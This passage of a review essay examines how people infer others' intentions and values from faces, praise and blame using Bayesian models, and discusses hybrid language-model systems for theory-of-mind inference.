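Wrongdoers also react to what they have done, so they can be judges of their own acts. In *Young children give transgressors the benefit of the doubt* (Proft, Waddington and Köymen, 2025), 216 German-speaking five-year-olds saw picture stories in which someone broke a grandmother's cups, ruined a friend's picture or broke a friend's necklace. The wrongdoer looked happy or shocked, or had a blank space for a face. The children judged whether the damage was deliberate.

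In the first study, pairs of children chose between a picture of an accident and a picture of a deliberate act. They mostly chose the deliberate act for happy wrongdoers and the accident for shocked ones, and were evenly divided when there was no face. In the second and third studies, children explained the damage without the pictures, in pairs in one study and alone in the other. They nearly always called it an accident when there was no face, and were about evenly divided when the wrongdoer smiled.

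An even split in these children's answers can still reflect a large effect of the smile, because they strongly expected an accident in the stories without a face. If a child starts out 95% sure of an accident and a smile lowers that to 50%, the child must think a smile is 19 times as likely after deliberate damage as after an accident. The figure is only illustrative, because the shares of answers aren't probabilities in any one child's mind.

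The change between studies also shows that the method matters. The first study's pictures may have reminded children that people sometimes do damage on purpose, and one of its practice stories was about a girl pulling her sister's hair. Proft and colleagues didn't ask about blame or punishment, so we don't know whether the children would still have wanted to punish someone whose damage they considered accidental.

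### When faces mislead

An expression usually fits several appraisals. A frown from Arthur could mean that he minds losing the money, feels cheated, or is embarrassed to have looked naive on television. Houlihan and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 emotion words, which separate feelings that may look alike on a face. Ong and colleagues point out that very good and very bad events can produce similar expressions, and that people from different cultures read faces differently. Some models, including the one for Grace, start from the emotion itself, on the assumption that observers recognise it correctly.

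Context can help. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* describes a standard Bayesian formula for combining the two:

P(emotion | situation, face) ∝ P(emotion | situation) × P(emotion | face) ÷ P(emotion)

Suppose happiness and sadness are equally common, and the probability of happiness is 0.2 given the situation alone and 0.8 given the face alone. An observer who uses both should consider the two emotions equally likely. But as the title indicates, people combine faces and situations only to a limited extent, and how well they do so varies with the emotion and the person.

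People can also hide or fake their feelings, and wrongdoers have a reason to look shocked. Suppose someone who breaks a cup by accident looks shocked with probability 0.8 and smiles with probability 0.05. Someone who breaks it on purpose and doesn't care how they look to others looks shocked with probability 0.1 and smiles with probability 0.7. If that person wants to seem innocent, the probability of looking shocked rises to 0.6 and the probability of smiling falls to 0.2. The table shows what an observer should conclude if they initially consider an accident and a deliberate act equally likely.

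| Wrongdoers who act on purpose | Probability of an accident after a shocked look | Probability of a deliberate act after a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Show what they feel | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Try to seem innocent | 0.57 | 0.80 |

If someone might be faking, the shocked look is almost worthless as evidence, but the smile is still fairly informative because nobody who wants to seem innocent would fake one. An observer who allows for an evaluator's aims when interpreting praise should do the same when interpreting facial expressions. Some characters in these experiments had good reason to hide their feelings, such as Grace when she wanted John dead, or someone who broke a necklace on purpose. But none of the experiments varied the strength of that reason, so they can't show whether people allow for faking. Wu and colleagues leave the effect of pressure to conceal emotions to future research.

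## How the models compare

The experiments so far differ in what observers had to infer and what evidence they had. The table compares nine of them.

| Case | Unknown to the observer | What the observer sees or hears | Forward model | Evaluator's own motives in the model? | Did researchers ask about values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping and hindering in a maze | What the large agent wants | Its movements | Planning, with a weight on the other's reward | No separate evaluator | Yes, as a choice of goals |
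| Dividing points | Weights on one's own and the other's points | Choices between two splits | Utility and the softmax rule | No separate evaluator | No, people predicted later choices |
| Sharing food | Desire, relationship or effort required | What a pair did | Reward less effort and discomfort | No separate evaluator | Yes, about desire for the food |
| Fifteen stories about blame | Ability, effort, knowledge, intention or closeness | Who got more blame | Each factor raises or lowers blame | No | Only about intention |
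| Fetching coffee | The path taken | Low, medium or high praise | Praise rises with total and additional cost | No | No |
| The fishermen | Strengths, choices or number of trees | Low, medium or high blame for each man | How unreasonable a choice was, plus its pivotality | No | No |
| Punishment for daxing | Wrongness of the act, and the authority's motives | No, mild or harsh punishment | The authority weighs justice, harm to the agent and its own gain | Yes | Yes, but only the authority's |
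| The Teacher's verdicts on offers | The Teacher's dislike of unequal splits | Whether the Teacher would accept | The Teacher's share less a penalty for inequality | Yes, the observer has to infer them | No, people decided on the Teacher's behalf |
| Grace's reactions | What Grace wanted and believed | The outcome, her face and sometimes her act | Belief, desire and outcome produce an expression | Her wishes, but not a wish to hide them | Yes |

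No experiment in the table tests the full inference from an evaluator's judgment to what the agent cares about. When observers heard praise or blame, researchers mostly asked them what had happened, though the stories about intention come closest to a question about values. When researchers asked about values directly, either observers had seen the person's own behaviour or face, or the question was about the values of the authority who punished.

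### One calculation with different parts

The models all combine a forward model, a set of hypotheses and some way of working backwards, usually Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent with values v does an act a, and an evaluator with standards and motives s responds with an evaluation e. An observer who hears only e would need this calculation:

P(v, s | e) ∝ P(v) × P(s) × the sum over all acts of P(e | a, s) × P(a | v)

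Each experiment tests part of the model. The games with points test P(a | v), the link from values to choices. The coffee maps and the fishing village test P(e | a, s) with s held fixed, because the evaluator always judges honestly and by ordinary standards. The punishment experiments let s vary, but participants judge how wrong the act was rather than what the agent wanted.

The forward models differ much more than the methods researchers use to reverse them. Davis and colleagues used nearly the same inference for coffee and fishing, but neither forward model would work in the other setting. Fishing and clearing trees both take a whole day, so the additional cost is zero for every fisherman. On the coffee maps, the employee's act always decides whether the co-worker gets coffee, so pivotality is always 1. Davis and colleagues would like a single model of praise and blame, but they aren't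 sure that the two follow the same principles.

Even models of blame in groups differ. In earlier tasks that Davis and colleagues describe, group members worked independently, and people held a member more responsible if that member's contribution had seemed critical beforehand. A contribution is more critical when everyone has to succeed than when one success is enough. In the fishing village, each man's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so Davis and colleagues replaced criticality with a model of what he should have done.

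The choice of forward model can reverse a conclusion. Davis and colleagues give an example from research on explanations. A friend who had to pass both biology and chemistry to get into medical school says they got in because they passed chemistry. When every cause is necessary, people tend to name the unusual one, so chemistry was probably the harder exam. When any one cause would have been enough, people tend to name the normal one. A listener who wrongly thought one exam was enough would therefore conclude that chemistry was the easier one.

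Only some models account for evaluators who are biased or strategic. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that someone might overpraise a person to encourage them, and that an observer who didn't know this would draw the wrong conclusion. Models that include the evaluator's motives, as the models of punishment do, correct this error, but the observer must then infer more.

### Why one evaluation fits many explanations

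Suppose an evaluator's praise equals the agent's regard for others minus the regard the evaluator expects from people. If Nadia gives Omar 3 units of praise, his regard could be 8 while she expects 5, or his regard could be 5 while she expects 2. This is an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknowns predict the same evidence. Hearing Nadia repeat her praise for the same act would not help tell these possibilities apart.

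More evaluators help only partly. Even when four people each judge the same three agents, giving an observer 12 judgments from which to infer seven unknowns (three agents' regard and four evaluators' standards), adding 1 to all seven leaves every judgment unchanged. The observer can therefore learn that Omar cares 3 units more than Priya, and that Nadia is stricter than her brother, but not whether anyone cares a lot or a little.

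In this version of the problem, an observer who knows Nadia's standard, perhaps from seeing her judge conduct that the observer also saw, can work out the other six unknowns. Direct evidence of how much Omar cares would work equally well. Real judgments are noisier and may depend on a grudge against one agent, so an observer would need more than one such piece of evidence. Davis and colleagues gave participants a single round of evaluations in each scenario. They suggest studying what people infer from several evaluators of the same event, or from one evaluator across several events.

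In the games with points, a participant's predictions could be erratic because the participant thinks the chooser is erratic or because the participant answers erratically. Stanley and colleagues use one temperature to model both because they can't distinguish the two from a short series of games.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a deeper problem for machines that learn human preferences from behaviour, which remains even when the agent is observed directly. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the rewards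 and always produces the observed behaviour.

The softmax rule gives a less artificial example. In the fishing village, a man's choices depend on β multiplied by the value he puts on each sack. A man with β = 1.3 who values each sack at +1 therefore chooses exactly like a man with β = −1.3 who values each sack at −1, and no number of choices could distinguish them. The second man wants the group to earn as little as possible but usually picks the option he likes less. Models of social inference exclude him by assuming that β is positive.

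Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out a person who wants the opposite of what he seems to want and always chooses what he wants least. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the person's values and the way he plans adds only a couple of minus signs, so this explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some empty explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. This requires little more than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation that predicts the behaviour can be much shorter.

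They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a real person is considerably more complex. It would have to specify the size of each bias and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. They also vary somewhat, since research has found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently.

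An evaluation can pass on such assumptions. If Andrew says that George forgot about the project, he has already attributed George's absence to bad planning rather than indifference. His judgment is useful to someone who wasn't there, particularly if he knows George well. But several classmates may agree with Andrew only because they make the same assumption. George's dismay at the failing grade would be better evidence that he cared, although even that inference assumes that people are dismayed by what they didn't want.

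The identification problem limits what an observer can know, but it doesn't count against these models as accounts of how observers think. Radkani and colleagues point out that their model of the authority only has to match how observers imagine an authority decides, and need not be correct or complete.

### Do people calculate this way?

Bayesian models of social inference mostly describe what the correct inference would be, not how people reach it. The neuroscientist David Marr called this level of description computational. Stanley and colleagues suggest that people may reach similar answers through shortcuts such as sampling. When two methods give the same answers, we can't tell from the answers alone which one a person used.

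An observer who literally did the full calculation would have to update about 4.8 million combinations after every choice, because each of the seven parameters has nine possible values. Stanley and colleagues tested a particle filter, which reduces the computation by tracking only a sample of the combinations. In simulations, its results correlated with those of the full calculation at more than 0.993, even when the sample contained only 5% of the combinations. But that is still about 240,000 combinations, so people would need a method that takes far less computation.

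Davis and colleagues raise the possibility that people might consider only a few hypotheses. They cite Lieder and Griffiths (2020), whose work concerns how people use limited mental resources, and Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*. Bramley and colleagues argue that people develop their understanding of the world by making small random changes to their current model, recombining parts of it and keeping what works, without ever having to search every possible model for the best one. The argument is about how people develop theories in general, but it could apply to blame too.

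Suppose an observer hears someone harshly blamed. The person may have been careless (prior 0.4) or unlucky (0.4), or the evaluator may have a grudge (0.2). The probability of harsh blame under these explanations is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. An observer who considers all three should put the probability of carelessness at 0.52, while one who never thinks of a grudge will put it at 0.75. Both think carelessness three times as likely as bad luck, so the second observer weighs those two explanations correctly against each other. An observer who starts with carelessness and makes small changes, such as supposing that the person was careless because they were tired, may take a long time to consider a grudge.

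As Davis and colleagues point out, observers also don't need to know what drives their own judgments, only how much blame they would give in each situation. Someone could imagine George idle, then hard at work, and notice which situation makes Andrew's anger seem natural. This would approximate Bayes' rule without explicit probabilities, provided the observer also accounted for how likely each situation was to begin with.

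Close fits to average answers are weak evidence about how individuals reason. If 73 of 100 observers are certain that George slacked and 27 are certain that Amanda did, their average matches the Bayesian answer of 0.73, although none of them holds a graded belief. Errors are more informative, such as the mismatch between judging and inferring in the coffee task. Varying the order of evidence could also help, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether an observer hears about the blame or the grudge first, but someone who revises a single guess might reach a different answer. The experiments are good evidence that people's conclusions depend on the right considerations, and in roughly the right direction, but they don't establish the mental process behind those conclusions.

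### From rating scales to ordinary speech

Participants heard that praise was "low", "medium" or "high", but in everyday life Andrew is more likely to say, "Well, Amanda worked hard." A listener will probably notice that he didn't mention George. Suppose Andrew would say this with probability 0.3 if only Amanda had worked hard and 0.05 if both had, since he would then normally mention both. The remark then raises the probability that George slacked from 0.5 to 0.86. To work this out, the listener has to consider what else Andrew could have said.

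Davis and colleagues suggest a hybrid for such cases, in which a language model handles the many ways people express themselves and a Bayesian model draws the inferences. Several research groups have built such systems, but to infer mental states from actions.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use a language model to propose hypotheses about what an agent wants and to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Their hybrid model then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. In their main task, an agent walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, comes within sight of it, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the agent probably prefers Japanese food. In that case, the hybrid using OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned a probability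 of 48.4% to the hypothesis, one of 20, that the agent liked Japanese food best and Chinese second. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when prompted to reason in steps. When the Japanese restaurant was open, the hybrid assigned this hypothesis only 0.3%.

A second study used ten routes and seven language models. With GPT-4o, the hybrid's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Gelpí and colleagues didn't collect human answers for this task, so the study didn't test how closely the hybrid matches people. Smaller language models generally gained more from having the Bayesian arithmetic done for them, while GPT-4o performed about as well when it did the arithmetic itself.

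Human scores are available for MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for objects in an apartment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about each person's goal.

| | All goal questions | When the person has a false belief | When the person has updated a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 74.0 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid with GPT-4 | 67.5 | 46.6 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4 alone | 34.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 |

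The hybrid's overall score is close to the human score, but the hybrid did better than people when someone had updated a belief and far worse when someone had a false one. Its weakness on false beliefs matters for social evaluation because blame often depends on whether the agent was mistaken. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a hybrid's advantage over a language model alone may now be smaller.

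Gelpí and colleagues also tried a more open-ended story. Carol is planning a surprise party and watches what her co-worker Alice eats on four occasions. Alice chooses Thai food once, and illness or a lack of options explains her other three choices. The hybrid gave a probability of 0.37 to Alice's true preferences, compared with 0.05 for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food. The result comes from one story, in which another language model played Alice. Gelpí and colleagues warn that considering many hypotheses takes a lot of computation, and that a language model may generate stereotyped ones.

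Work in 2026 has moved further from laboratory mazes. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that two earlier hybrids, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume that people are looking for objects in a household. A later system, AutoToM, chooses the relevant variables and builds the Bayesian model itself. Chen and colleagues kept their model of relationships fixed and used a language model to supply the details of each story, typically two to four other things the pair could have done. They argue that inverse planning is a more plausible account of human thought if people apply it to a short list like this. Of these systems, theirs has the best evidence of matching human judgments. But the researchers, not the language model, wrote the utility function, which includes the assumption that intimacy makes sharing less awkward.

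A hybrid would also need a forward model of the evaluator to interpret praise and blame. Researchers could start with the coffee task. They could ask co-workers to thank the employee in their own words, then compare what the system and human observers infer from the thanks. The language model would then supply many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, including what counts as a generous favour and how warmly people normally express thanks. Chen and colleagues told their language model to answer as a regular adult from the United States, and they warn that such instructions don't fully correct a model's bias towards Western norms. A system with those assumptions could misread restrained thanks from someone in another culture as a sign that the employee had done very little.
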